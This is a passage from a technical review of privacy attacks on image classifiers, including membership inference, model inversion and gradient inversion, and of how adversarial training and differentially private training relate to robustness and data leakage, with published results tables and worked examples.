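The second explanation is that each training image has more influence on a robust model. Adversarial training fits the network to a whole region around each image, so removing one image could change the model more. To measure this, the team removed ten CIFAR-10 images at a time, one from each class, retrained the network, and compared its confidence on those images with and without them in training. Over six rounds, covering 60 images, the differences were larger for the robust network.

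Sixty images are a small sample, and retraining changes a network's confidence somewhat even when no image is removed. The two explanations also overlap, because if a network withstands attacks on an image only when that image was in its training set, the image both has a large influence on the network and adds to the generalisation gap.

Leakage varied by class. The strongest attack tried to push each image towards each of the nine wrong labels, then passed the model's outputs to a small network trained to recognise which images were in the training set. The attack was right 91% of the time for cats, 83% to 84% for birds, deer and dogs, and 69% for cars. The four animal classes are also among those with the lowest robust accuracy on test images. If a network fits the training images of every class, the classes with low test accuracy have the largest gaps between training and test accuracy.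 Without the same figures for a standard model, it is unclear how much of the variation comes from adversarial training.

### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Song and colleagues left open whether making a model more robust necessarily makes it leak more about its training examples, but one of their experiments suggests that it doesn't. They added a penalty to PGD training that makes the network's raw scores on clean and perturbed images follow similar distributions. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised robust test accuracy from 68.1% to 78.7% and lowered the accuracy of the best membership inference attack from 64.5% to 51.5%, below the standard model's. Clean test accuracy fell by 4 points. On Yale Face, robust test accuracy rose by 11 points and the attack's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%, which was still above the standard model's 55.9%.

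A small calculation shows how robust training can reduce leakage even without such a penalty. Suppose two classes differ on four features, with centres at +1 and −1, and also have 1,000 features that are pure noise. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1, and there are 200 training examples. A linear classifier that maximises the average margin, for a fixed length of its weight vector, sets each weight in proportion to

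$$m_k=\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}y_i\,x_{ik}$$

where y is +1 or −1. Each training example contributes to these averages, including its own noise. This raises its margin by about 1,004/200, or 5, compared with a new example. Margins have a standard deviation of about 3, so an attacker who knows the best threshold guesses membership correctly 80% of the time.

Now train the classifier against l-infinity attacks of radius 0.25. The best weights become

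$$w_k\propto \mathrm{sign}(m_k)\,\max(|m_k|-0.25,\,0)$$

The averages of the noise features have a standard deviation of only 0.07, so almost all of them get a weight of zero. The classifier can no longer memorise the noise, and the attacker's accuracy falls to about 50.3%, barely better than chance. With deep networks, the attacker's accuracy can rise instead, because these networks have enough capacity to fit the perturbed training images one by one.

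Leakage was also not strongly correlated with robust accuracy among the RobustBench models. Croce and colleagues attacked these models using their confidence on adversarial images and found that leakage varied widely, with some robust models leaking less than the standard one. Leakage mostly followed the generalisation gap. The confidence attack did little better than the simple label attack.

This agrees with the earlier CIFAR-10 result, where confidence on perturbed images added about a point. The two studies mainly differ in the models they tested. The PGD network in the 2019 study fitted 96% of its training images under attack, whereas many RobustBench models came from methods designed to reduce robust overfitting. RobustBench has only one standard model, which again limits what the comparison can show about adversarial training itself.

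### Why average accuracy is a weak measure

Two attacks can have the same average accuracy but pose very different threats to privacy. Suppose a model labels all its training examples and 90% of its test examples correctly, and an attacker has to tell equal numbers of the two apart. The simple attack guesses that every correctly labeled example is a member of the training set. It flags all the members and 90% of the non-members, so it is right 55% of the time. A second attack flags 10% of the members and no non-members, and is also right 55% of the time. When the first attack flags someone, its guess is barely more reliable than chance, whereas the second attack's is always correct.

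Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate, the share of members that an attack identifies, at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% of non-members. By this standard, the attack with 74.5% accuracy gives poor evidence that any particular example is a member. It labels 96% of members as members, but also 47% of non-members. If only 1% of the candidates are members, about 2% of its positive guesses are correct.

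The usual attack for this measurement is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini's team published in 2022. A single confidence threshold works badly because some images are easy for any model, whether or not it trained on them. LiRA sets a separate standard for each image:

1. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them include the image in question.
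2. Each model's confidence p in the correct label becomes a score, φ = ln(p/(1 − p)), whose distribution is close to a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the image and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. The attacker computes the score of the target model and compares the height of the two curves at that point:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal N(\phi\,;\,\mu_{\mathrm{in}},\sigma_{\mathrm{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(\phi\,;\,\mu_{\mathrm{out}},\sigma_{\mathrm{out}}^2)}$$

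In an invented example, reference models give an ordinary cat photograph an average score of 6 if they trained on it and 5.8 if they didn't. For a strange photograph, the averages are 4 and −2. All the standard deviations are 1. The target model gives the ordinary photograph a score of 7, or 99.9% confidence, which multiplies the odds of membership by only 1.2. It gives the strange one a score of 3, or 95% confidence, which multiplies the odds by more than 160,000. Ranking the photographs by confidence alone would put the ordinary one first, even though the evidence of membership is much stronger for the strange one.

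LiRA normally scores an image along with slightly shifted or flipped copies of it. Adding adversarially perturbed copies might strengthen the attack on robust models, since perturbation helped the simpler attacks.

### Does LiRA understate or overstate the risk?

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argued that LiRA evaluations hide the risk to the most vulnerable people, because even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is averaged over the whole dataset. Their extreme example is a program that reveals whether one particular person is in the training set and nothing about anyone else. With a large enough dataset, it passes the usual evaluation, even though that person has no privacy.

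To find out how much the risk varies between images in practice, they used 20,000 standard models, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set. Across the dataset, LiRA identified 4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For the most vulnerable image, it succeeded 99.9% of the time, with the false-positive rate measured over repeated training runs. The most vulnerable images were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

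Few researchers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues proposed planting 500 "canaries", examples designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. Randomly mislabelled images work well for ordinary training, and 64 models are then enough. When the researchers matched the canaries and attacks to each of five privacy defences, they measured between 2 and more than 50 times as much leakage as a dataset-wide evaluation did. One defence, which trains its final model only on synthetic images, looked among the most private in the dataset-wide evaluation, but LiRA identified 72% of its canaries.

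None of the five defences was adversarial training against perturbed inputs, but robust models may also leave some images especially exposed. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, a network withstood attacks on the hardest CIFAR-10 images only if it had trained on them. Checking whether the network still labels one of these images correctly under attack would therefore reveal, without error, whether the image was in the training set, though this is close to the worst case for privacy.

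Jebreel and colleagues (2026) argued in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier tests overstated LiRA's strength by attacking badly overfitted models. They also objected that those tests set thresholds using the target model's training data, which real attackers would not have. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with thresholds set on reference models to give a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. Precision is the share of examples identified as members that are members, assuming that 1% of candidates are.

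| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Test loss ÷ training loss | True-positive rate (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LiRA set-up | 93.6 | 71 | 10.2 | 51 |
| More regularisation | 94.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 22 |
| Also pretrained on ImageNet | 97.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 5 |

A stricter threshold, with a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, raised LiRA's precision to 95%, 67% and 49%, but LiRA found only 4%, 0.2% and 0.1% of the members. The pretrained model also had a different architecture, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference in the last row.

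The images that LiRA flagged also changed from run to run. Jebreel and colleagues repeated the whole attack twelve times at the stricter threshold, changing only the random seed. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one repetition but only 367 in all twelve. Its ranking of images by vulnerability was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between repetitions.

The two critiques are compatible. A regularised model can leak little on average and still expose a few unusual people. The 367 images suggest that some examples are at risk in every run. An outside attacker may struggle to exploit this, but someone deciding whether to release a model should check the most exposed examples.

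Jebreel and colleagues found that, across 41 training set-ups, models whose test loss was less than twice their training loss were much less vulnerable to attacks that infer which examples were used in training. They did not test adversarially trained models, so their reassuring results may not apply to such models. A PGD-trained network that correctly classifies 96% of its training images but only 47% of its test images under adversarial perturbation is clearly overfitted on perturbed images. Comparing its losses on perturbed training and test images would be an easy first check, though a low ratio of test to training loss can also mean that the model has learned little.

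Running LiRA on robust models takes a lot of compute. Training 256 standard reference networks on CIFAR-10 took Jebreel and colleagues about 29 hours. Seven-step adversarial training needs roughly eight times as many gradient computations, so the same audit of a robust model could take more than a week.

### Early stopping, more data and regularisation

Early stopping should help most when the robust gap grows late in training. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% and fell to 48.6% by the end. Suppose, using invented figures, that robust training accuracy was 65% at that peak and 90% at the end. The simple attack's accuracy would rise from 54% to 71%, so stopping at the peak would improve both robustness and privacy. Croce and colleagues expected early stopping to reduce leakage for this reason, but they did not test it separately.

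Early stopping may help standard models less. The overfitted networks in the table's first row already used early stopping based on validation accuracy, but their test loss was still 71 times their training loss. Clean accuracy often stays steady while the network grows more confident on its training images. In adversarial training, robust validation accuracy falls, which gives a clearer signal to stop.

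The evidence that more training data reduces leakage is also indirect. In the 2019 experiments, the best attack on a standard CIFAR-10 network was right 57.4% of the time when the network was trained on the full training set and 71.5% when it was trained on a fifth of it, although the second network was also smaller. More data usually narrows the robust gap, so it should reduce average leakage. But it may not protect an unusual image unless the new data include similar ones.

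Changing the model's reported confidence is a less dependable defense. Song and colleagues found that temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 made their attacks less accurate. But someone who sees all the probabilities and knows the temperature can undo the scaling, and the label attack on perturbed images doesn't use confidence.

### DeMem

Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, tried to reduce leakage from the examples that a model memorises most. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability when that example is left out. Estimating this score requires training thousands of models, so they used the loss as a substitute. On CIFAR-100, the rank correlation between loss and memorisation score was 0.50 for training images and 0.78 for test images.

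DeMem adds the variance of the losses in each batch to the training objective:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}}=L+\lambda\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2$$

where ℓ̄ is the average loss of the N examples. Luo and Li describe this as a penalty on high-loss examples that stops the model from memorising them. The formula suggests a different mechanism. If L is the average loss, the gradient of the total is

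$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{total}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1+2\lambda(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\big]\nabla\ell_i$$

Examples with above-average loss therefore get more weight. With λ = 1 and an average loss of 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 4, while one with a loss of 0.05 gets 0.1. DeMem may work mainly by keeping the network from becoming extremely confident on easy examples.

Luo and Li measured leakage by training 128 ResNet-50 models per method, each on about half the images, and attacking them with LiRA. The table gives results without and with DeMem.

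| Without → with DeMem (%) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Members identified at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 81.3 → 80.1 | 36.0 → 35.0 | 20.3 → 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.8 → 80.8 | 44.4 → 42.9 | 12.1 → 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 50.9 → 50.5 | 15.8 → 15.6 | 67.2 → 64.7 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 49.4 → 49.3 | 18.9 → 16.8 | 52.6 → 47.8 |

DeMem worked best with PGD training on CIFAR-10, where it cut the share of identified members by more than a third and lowered clean and robust accuracy by about one point. Adding DP-SGD instead of DeMem to the same training reduced clean accuracy to about 39%. On CIFAR-100, DeMem helped much less. With TRADES, it reduced the share of identified members by 9% in relative terms and robust accuracy by 11%.

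TRADES without DeMem did better than PGD training with it. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified about 12% of members in both cases, but robust accuracy was 44% for TRADES against 35% for PGD. On CIFAR-100, TRADES both leaked less and was more robust.

The leakage from these robust models is high even compared with the overfitted standard models that Jebreel and colleagues tested, where LiRA's true-positive rate was only about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on CIFAR-100. This comparison is weak evidence about adversarial training itself, because the studies used different architectures and training, and Luo and Li did not report results for a matching standard model.

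Their PGD models also had low robust accuracy, partly because the training sets were smaller. Robust overfitting may also have contributed, in which case stopping training earlier could improve both robustness and privacy. A fair test of DeMem would compare it with PGD training stopped at its best validation checkpoint, and would measure leakage on mislabelled canaries as well as on the whole dataset.

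## Is it easier to reconstruct training images from a robust model?

Training images usually seem easier to reconstruct from a robust model, but this depends on how researchers judge the reconstructions. Attacks on robust models tend to produce recognisable pictures, and training a face classifier to be less robust makes faces much harder to reconstruct. But in a comparison of face classifiers with and without adversarial training, the robust models leaked more by one automatic measure and less by another.

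### How model inversion works

Suppose an attacker has a copy of a face classifier and wants to know what one of the people in its training set looks like. The simplest attack starts with a plain grey image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the classifier's raw score for that person, $s_c$:

$$X_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\big(X_t+\eta\,\nabla_X s_c(X_t)\big)$$

This is much like PGD with step size η, but it targets a chosen label and clips pixels only to the valid range.

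Against a standard network, the result usually looks like noise, because many meaningless patterns raise the score steeply. Newer attacks therefore search only among realistic faces. They use an image generator G, a network trained on photographs of other people to turn a list of numbers z into a face. The attacker generates many random faces and keeps those the classifier scores highest for the target. The attacker then adjusts z by following the gradient through both networks until the classifier confidently assigns G(z) to the target, and keeps the best results.

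The output is a new picture of the person, not a copy of a training photograph. Such a picture can seriously violate someone's privacy when each class is one person, but a typical picture of a bird reveals little about any training image.

Inversion doesn't need the memorisation that membership inference exploits. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained a ResNet-152 on faces with shuffled names. It memorised 99.6% of the training labels, so anyone who knew those labels could identify its training images almost perfectly, but inversion failed. They also trained another network after deleting 97.8% of the pixels from every training image. Inversion still recovered the right person in 59% of attempts, compared with 63% for a network of similar accuracy trained on complete images.

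### Why a robust model's gradients may help

Adversarial training makes the score insensitive to small, meaningless changes, so the attacker has to change something visible, such as the shape of the eyes or mouth. A generator can also follow only the part of the gradient that leads to other realistic faces. One measure of this is

$$\cos\varphi=\frac{\|P\,g\|}{\|g\|}$$

where g is the gradient with respect to the image and P keeps only the directions in which the generator can move. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, measured an average of 0.14 for an undefended ResNet-152 and 0.42 for an adversarially trained one. Squaring these values gives the usable share of the gradient's squared length, which is about 2% for the first network and 18% for the second.

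This supports the proposed mechanism, but the measure predicted leakage poorly across 48 models. One defended model had a higher value on this measure than the undefended model. It leaked very little under the usual attack, but much more when the attacker changed the loss and step size.

### Early evidence from CIFAR-10

In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a standard VGG16, a standard WRN-28-10 and a WRN-28-10 adversarially trained at 10/255. Starting from a grey image, the basic attack got the standard WRN-28-10 to label the image "bird" within 3 steps, but the image was mostly repeated, fractal-like patterns. The robust network needed 1,136 steps, and the result looked like a single bird.

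The team also tried optimising the image at several resolutions, which helped with the standard networks but not the robust one. In a third attack, they trained a generator against each classifier. For the standard networks, the generator learned to add a little noise that fooled the classifier, so its images mostly reflected the attacker's own photographs.

Mejia and colleagues measured success by the l2 distance between each reconstruction and the most similar training image, which they found using the classifier's own features. The average distance was 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the standard WRN-28-10 and 132.5 for VGG16. But they selected the nearest images separately for each network and didn't measure distances to images outside the training set. The robust reconstructions may simply look more like birds in general. They acknowledged that better measures were needed to distinguish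 recovering one image from recovering general trends.

The robust WRN-28-10 also trained for 200 epochs, compared with 100 for the standard one, and had a larger gap between training and validation accuracy (21 points compared with 11). Adversarial training may therefore not explain the whole difference in reconstruction.

### Defences that reduce leakage also reduce robustness

Torp and colleagues tested whether, conversely, defences against inversion make models easier to fool. Their main regression used ResNet-18 and ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, which contains photographs of 530 celebrities, and on a 1,000-person subset of CelebA.

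It covered undefended networks and three defences. MID limits how much information about a photograph reaches the network's final features. BiDO penalises statistical dependence between photographs and internal features. TL-DMI starts with a network pretrained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private ones. An extra variant of TL-DMI on CelebA brought the total to 18 models.

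They attacked each model with the Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA), whose face generator had not trained on any of the targeted people. Leakage was the share of reconstructions that a separate Inception-v3 classifier assigned to the right person. They also measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at l-infinity radii of 0.031 (about 8/255), 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. Here are the results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub:

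| Percent | Undefended | BiDO | MID | TL-DMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 88.2 | 78.0 | 39.1 | 19.0 |
| Clean accuracy | 95.8 | 92.8 | 95.0 | 91.1 |
| Robust accuracy, radius 0.0025 | 12.2 | 12.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy, radius 0.0005 | 89.9 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy, radius 0.00001 | 96.0 | 92.3 | 92.8 | 86.7 |

At 8/255, the 18 models had almost no robust accuracy, so the regression used only the smaller radii:

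$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{leakage})=\beta_0+\beta_1A_{\mathrm{clean}}+\beta_2A_{0.0025}+\beta_3A_{0.0005}+\beta_4A_{0.00001}$$

Each A is an accuracy, and the logit keeps predicted leakage between 0 and 100%. The pseudo-R², a measure of fit where 1 is best, was 0.95, and predictions were off by about 4 points on average. Torp and colleagues also fitted 56 versions of the regression and report that the relation held in all of them.

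The close fit is less impressive than it looks because the regression has five coefficients for only 18 models, which are a few methods repeated across two datasets and two architectures. Even the largest radius in the regression is less than one brightness level of an ordinary image file, so the result compares more and less fragile models, none of which are robust in the usual sense.

Torp and colleagues also concluded that clean accuracy predicts little once robust accuracy is known. But robust accuracy at a radius of 0.00001 is almost the same as clean accuracy for most of the models, so the regression can't reliably separate the effects of the two.

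As Torp and colleagues had expected, the relation did not hold for four other defences (NegLS, Trap-MID and two versions of RoLSS), which work mainly by disrupting the attacker's gradients.

### Making a model less robust on purpose

A correlation can't show that robustness causes leakage, so Torp and colleagues also ran an experiment. Their anti-adversarial training adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

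$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\min_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y'),\qquad y'\neq y$$

The program slightly changes a photograph of one person so that the network labels it as someone else, then trains the network to label the photograph with that wrong name. The network learns to rely on patterns that people can't see.

They trained ten ResNet-152s on FaceScrub and randomly assigned five to this treatment. Leakage was 84% in the untreated networks and 6.5% in the treated ones. Loss of accuracy doesn't explain the drop, because the treated network in their main results had 93.9% clean accuracy, about 2 points below the undefended network. Smith and colleagues later attacked a network treated this way with stronger methods, and leakage stayed at about 6%.

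This is good evidence that reliance on fragile features makes this kind of reconstruction harder. It doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training makes reconstruction easier, because standard networks already leak a lot and making them more robust may not increase the leakage much.

### Stronger attacks and a second judge

Smith and colleagues ran the missing comparison as part of a larger study. They tested 13 kinds of training: no defence, nine inversion defences (including anti-adversarial training), two strengths of adversarial training, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. They applied each to ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 on both face datasets, producing 52 models. The study came from the same laboratory and reused many of the first study's networks, so it isn't an independent replication.

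They raised PPA's learning rate tenfold and replaced its loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or cross-entropy with a target slightly above 100%. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy vanishes at very high confidence, but a target of 105% keeps it from vanishing.

These changes increased leakage for 25 of the 26 combinations of ResNet-152 training method and dataset. Leakage from the NegLS defence on FaceScrub rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. NegLS had mostly made the usual attack fail without removing the information from the model, much as gradient masking makes a model look robust when it isn't.

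They also evaluated the same reconstructions with a second Inception-v3, adversarially trained at 8/255. Each cell below gives the leakage from ResNet-152 under PPA, then the highest leakage across PPA and its two variants. The weaker and stronger training radii were 0.01 and 0.031 on FaceScrub, and 0.0025 and 0.01 on CelebA.

| Leakage (%) | Undefended | Weaker adversarial training | Stronger adversarial training |
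|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, standard judge | 82.3 / 96.9 | 67.6 / 84.2 | 43.0 / 63.2 |
| FaceScrub, robust judge | 46.3 / 76.4 | 93.4 / 97.0 | 90.1 / 96.0 |
| CelebA, standard judge | 45.9 / 69.5 | 41.5 / 56.9 | 26.6 / 36.4 |
| CelebA, robust judge | 51.8 / 66.2 | 71.3 / 71.3 | 73.4 / 73.4 |

After adversarial training, measured leakage was lower with the standard judge but higher with the robust judge. A different generator-based attack on the FaceScrub networks gave the same reversal.

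Neither judge is clearly right, and Smith and colleagues treat neither as ground truth. The standard judge may respond to patterns that people can't see in reconstructions from standard networks, or miss visible features in those from robust networks. The robust judge may score reconstructions from robust networks higher because it learned features similar to theirs.

A third measure is the distance between each reconstruction and the person's real training photographs, computed from the features of a separate face-recognition network. On FaceScrub, the undefended network's reconstructions were closest under the strongest attack (0.71, against 0.76 and 0.83 for the robust networks). On CelebA, reconstructions from the network with weaker adversarial training were closest by a small margin (0.82, against 0.84 for the undefended network). Asking people to match the reconstructed faces to real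 photographs would be a more direct test.

The three networks for each dataset had the same architecture and standard training settings, so this comparison is much better than the one on CIFAR-10, but it included only one network of each kind. The stronger adversarial training on FaceScrub also produced only 12.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a more robust face classifier might leak a different amount.

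### Does robustness predict leakage more generally?

Smith and colleagues fitted the same kind of regression to 16 models, covering undefended networks and the original three defences, and tested it on 32 others. They left out anti-adversarial training. With the usual attack and the standard judge, the predictions had a root-mean-square error of 28 points and a pseudo-R² of 0.60. With the stronger attacks and the robust judge, the error fell to 16 points and the pseudo-R² rose to 0.74.

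Much of this improvement depends on the judge. For the FaceScrub ResNet-152 with stronger adversarial training, the first regression's coefficients predict about 96% leakage, but the standard judge measured 43%. The final regression predicts about 98%, and the robust judge measured 96%. If the robust judge overestimates leakage from robust networks, the final regression also overstates how well robustness predicts leakage.

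The individual coefficients are also unstable. With the other accuracies held constant, higher accuracy at the smallest radius predicted more leakage in the first study and less in the second. The regressions support a broad link between robustness and leakage in face classifiers, but they do not establish exactly how much privacy is lost for a given gain in robustness.

### Reconstructing images from shared gradients

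In federated learning, participants keep their images and send weight gradients to a central server. If the server is malicious, it can try to work out the images from these gradients, including images from participants who use adversarial training. Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, first recover each image's features, the numbers that enter the network's last layer, and then search for an image that produces them. For an image with features r and correct label y, the gradient of the last layer's weights for class y is

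$$-(1-p_y)\,r$$

where $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the correct label. Other images in the batch add their own features, weighted by their confidence in class y.

If a standard network is 99.9% confident about an image, that image's features have a weight of 0.001. If the other 255 images average 80% confidence, with their errors spread evenly over 999 wrong labels, their features have a combined weight of 0.05, 50 times as much. If an attack during training lowers confidence to 30% on every image, the image's own features have a weight of 0.7 and dominate the other images' combined 0.18.

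Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18 and batches of 256 ImageNet images. They recovered the features almost perfectly for about 3,500 of 5,000 images from a robust network, compared with fewer than 1,000 from a standard one. They then searched for images with those features, which produced many recognisable pictures with robust networks but only meaningless patterns with standard ones.

The attack assumes that each participant takes only one training step before sending a gradient and that no two images in a batch share a label. In a batch of 256 random images from 1,000 equally common classes, more than a fifth would share a label with another image. The experiment gave the attacker five batches for each image and counted only the best result, so the reported results leave out most of the effect of shared labels.

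In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) found that earlier attacks were impractical when participants also updated their batch-normalisation statistics, the running averages that many networks use to rescale their features, and developed an attack that worked in that setting. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that more recent attacks use image generators and combine gradients from several rounds of training. The older results may therefore understate what an attacker can now recover from either kind of network.

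## Does differentially private training weaken adversarial robustness?

Differentially private training often weakens adversarial robustness, but the privacy guarantee itself isn't the cause. Two networks with the same guarantee can differ greatly in robustness because of settings that don't affect privacy. On handwritten digits, heavy privacy noise made networks much easier to fool. In some other experiments, private models withstood attacks at least as well as ordinary ones.

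### What the guarantee covers

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be datasets that differ in one record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here ε is the privacy budget, not the attacker's radius, and a smaller ε means more privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 2, one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 7.4, apart from δ.

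This directly limits membership inference. An attack's true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack on a model trained with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 can recognise a member at most 0.74% of the time. The limit applies to every record, including the mislabelled images that LiRA exposes most easily, and to attackers who know all the other records. But it loosens quickly as ε grows, reaching about 15% at ε = 5 and ruling out almost nothing at ε = 8.

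The definition of differential privacy compares models trained on different data, whereas an adversarial attack keeps the model fixed and changes the test image. A procedure that ignores the private data and always returns the same published network satisfies the definition with ε = 0, whether that network is robust or fragile. Any effect on robustness must therefore come from the algorithm used to provide privacy.

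### One step of DP-SGD

The usual algorithm is DP-SGD. In each step, the program computes a separate gradient g_i for each of the b examples in a batch, shortens any gradient longer than a clipping threshold C, and adds noise to the sum:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|_2/C)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big)$$

Suppose two examples have gradients of length 4 and 0.5, and C is 1. The program divides the first gradient by 4 and leaves the second alone, so their lengths become 1 and 0.5. This reduces the first example's influence from eight times the second's to twice the second's. The program then sums the resulting gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate of the sum, divides by the batch size and updates the weights θ at learning rate η.

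The noise can be larger than the sum of the clipped gradients. With σ = 1.3, C = 1 and a batch of 256, that sum has a length of at most 256, while the noise in a network with 400,000 weights has a length of about 820. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step, while the gradients tend to point in similar directions.

The privacy budget depends on σ, the number of steps and the share of the data in each batch, but not on C or η. Raising C tenfold lets one example move the sum ten times as far, but it also makes the noise ten times as large. Developers can therefore choose C and η without affecting the privacy budget, except for the small amount of privacy they lose by tuning on the private data.

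### Evidence that private models are easier to attack

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained a small network on MNIST with σ = 1.3, C = 1 and a privacy budget below 5. Its clean accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 99.1% after ordinary training. The table gives robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, with l-infinity radii on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

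| Robust accuracy (%) | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.4 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| DP-SGD | 60.9 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

At a radius of 0.1, the attack lowered the private network's accuracy by 36 points and the ordinary network's by 19, so the private network's lower starting point doesn't explain the gap. Under FGSM, a weaker attack that takes a single gradient step, the gap reached 15.4 points at a radius of 0.12. The private network also did worse without an attacker, with 28% accuracy on brightened digits compared with 97% for the ordinary network.

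The CIFAR-10 evidence is weaker. The private network's clean accuracy was 11 points lower, so Tursynbek and colleagues considered a comparison under attack uninformative and estimated distances to the decision boundary instead. The private network's average distance was 11% shorter. However, the reported l2 distances are smaller than the l-infinity ones, which is impossible for the same images on the same scale.

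They also found settings in which private training seemed to improve robustness. With C at 3 or more, accuracy on MNIST stopped falling as the FGSM radius grew, and it levelled off at a higher value for larger C. This plateau is a warning sign, because an attacker with a larger radius can still use every smaller perturbation and should eventually succeed on every image.

### How gradient masking hid the weakness

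*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* examined these settings on MNIST with two small networks. The team attacked only images that each model had classified correctly, which removes differences in clean accuracy from the comparison. On one of the networks, PGD levelled off in the same way when σ was 2 or 3 and C was 10.

Two other attacks gave different results. CW, a gradient attack, here searches for the smallest l2 change that alters the predicted label. The boundary attack, which needs only the predicted label, starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The table gives results for the network on which PGD had levelled off.

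| Training | l2 change CW needed | Boundary attack success, l2 radius 1 (%) | Boundary attack success, l2 radius 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1 | 83.2 |
| Clipping only, C = 10 | 1.38 | 17.0 | 71.7 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 1.37 | 21.6 | 70.9 |
| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 0.45 | 86.9 | 99.9 |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 0.29 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| σ = 2, C = 7, 20 epochs instead of 50 | 1.82 | 82.7 | 99.8 |

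The network with σ = 2 and C = 10 had resisted PGD, but the boundary attack fooled it on 98% of images at radius 1. Masking can also make a network look more robust than it is under CW. CW needed a larger change to fool the network in the last row than to fool the ordinary network, but the boundary attack succeeded more than four times as often against the last-row network at radius 1.

The gradients explain both results. In the first dense layer, the ordinary network's gradients ranged from about −10 to 10. Those in the private versions reached ±200, and more of them were exactly zero. With large gradients, a small change to the image can have a large effect, and the zeros cause the masking.

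The networks with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 or 10 have the same privacy guarantee, but the boundary attack's success rate at radius 1 was 22% with C = 1 and 87% with C = 10. The network with C = 1 was about as robust as the ordinary one, and so was the network trained with clipping but no noise. In this architecture, the damage came from large amounts of noise. In the other architecture, the CW attack needed a change of 1.21 to fool the ordinary network and a smaller change to fool every private one, from 1.06 with σ = 1.3 and C = 1 down to 0.15 with σ = 3 and C = 10.

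### Private models that matched or beat ordinary ones

Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argued that earlier researchers had chosen poor settings. In their main experiment, they took a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and privately trained only a linear classifier on its features, using CIFAR-10 with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001. They tuned one set of models for clean accuracy and another for robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 2/255. The table gives accuracy under 20 steps of l-infinity PGD.

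| Accuracy (%) | Private, tuned for clean | Ordinary, tuned for clean | Private, tuned for robust | Ordinary, tuned for robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.9 | 94.6 | 89.7 | 94.3 |
| 2/255 | 33.2 | 59.6 | 81.1 | 79.8 |
| 4/255 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 0 | 39.6 | 8.1 |

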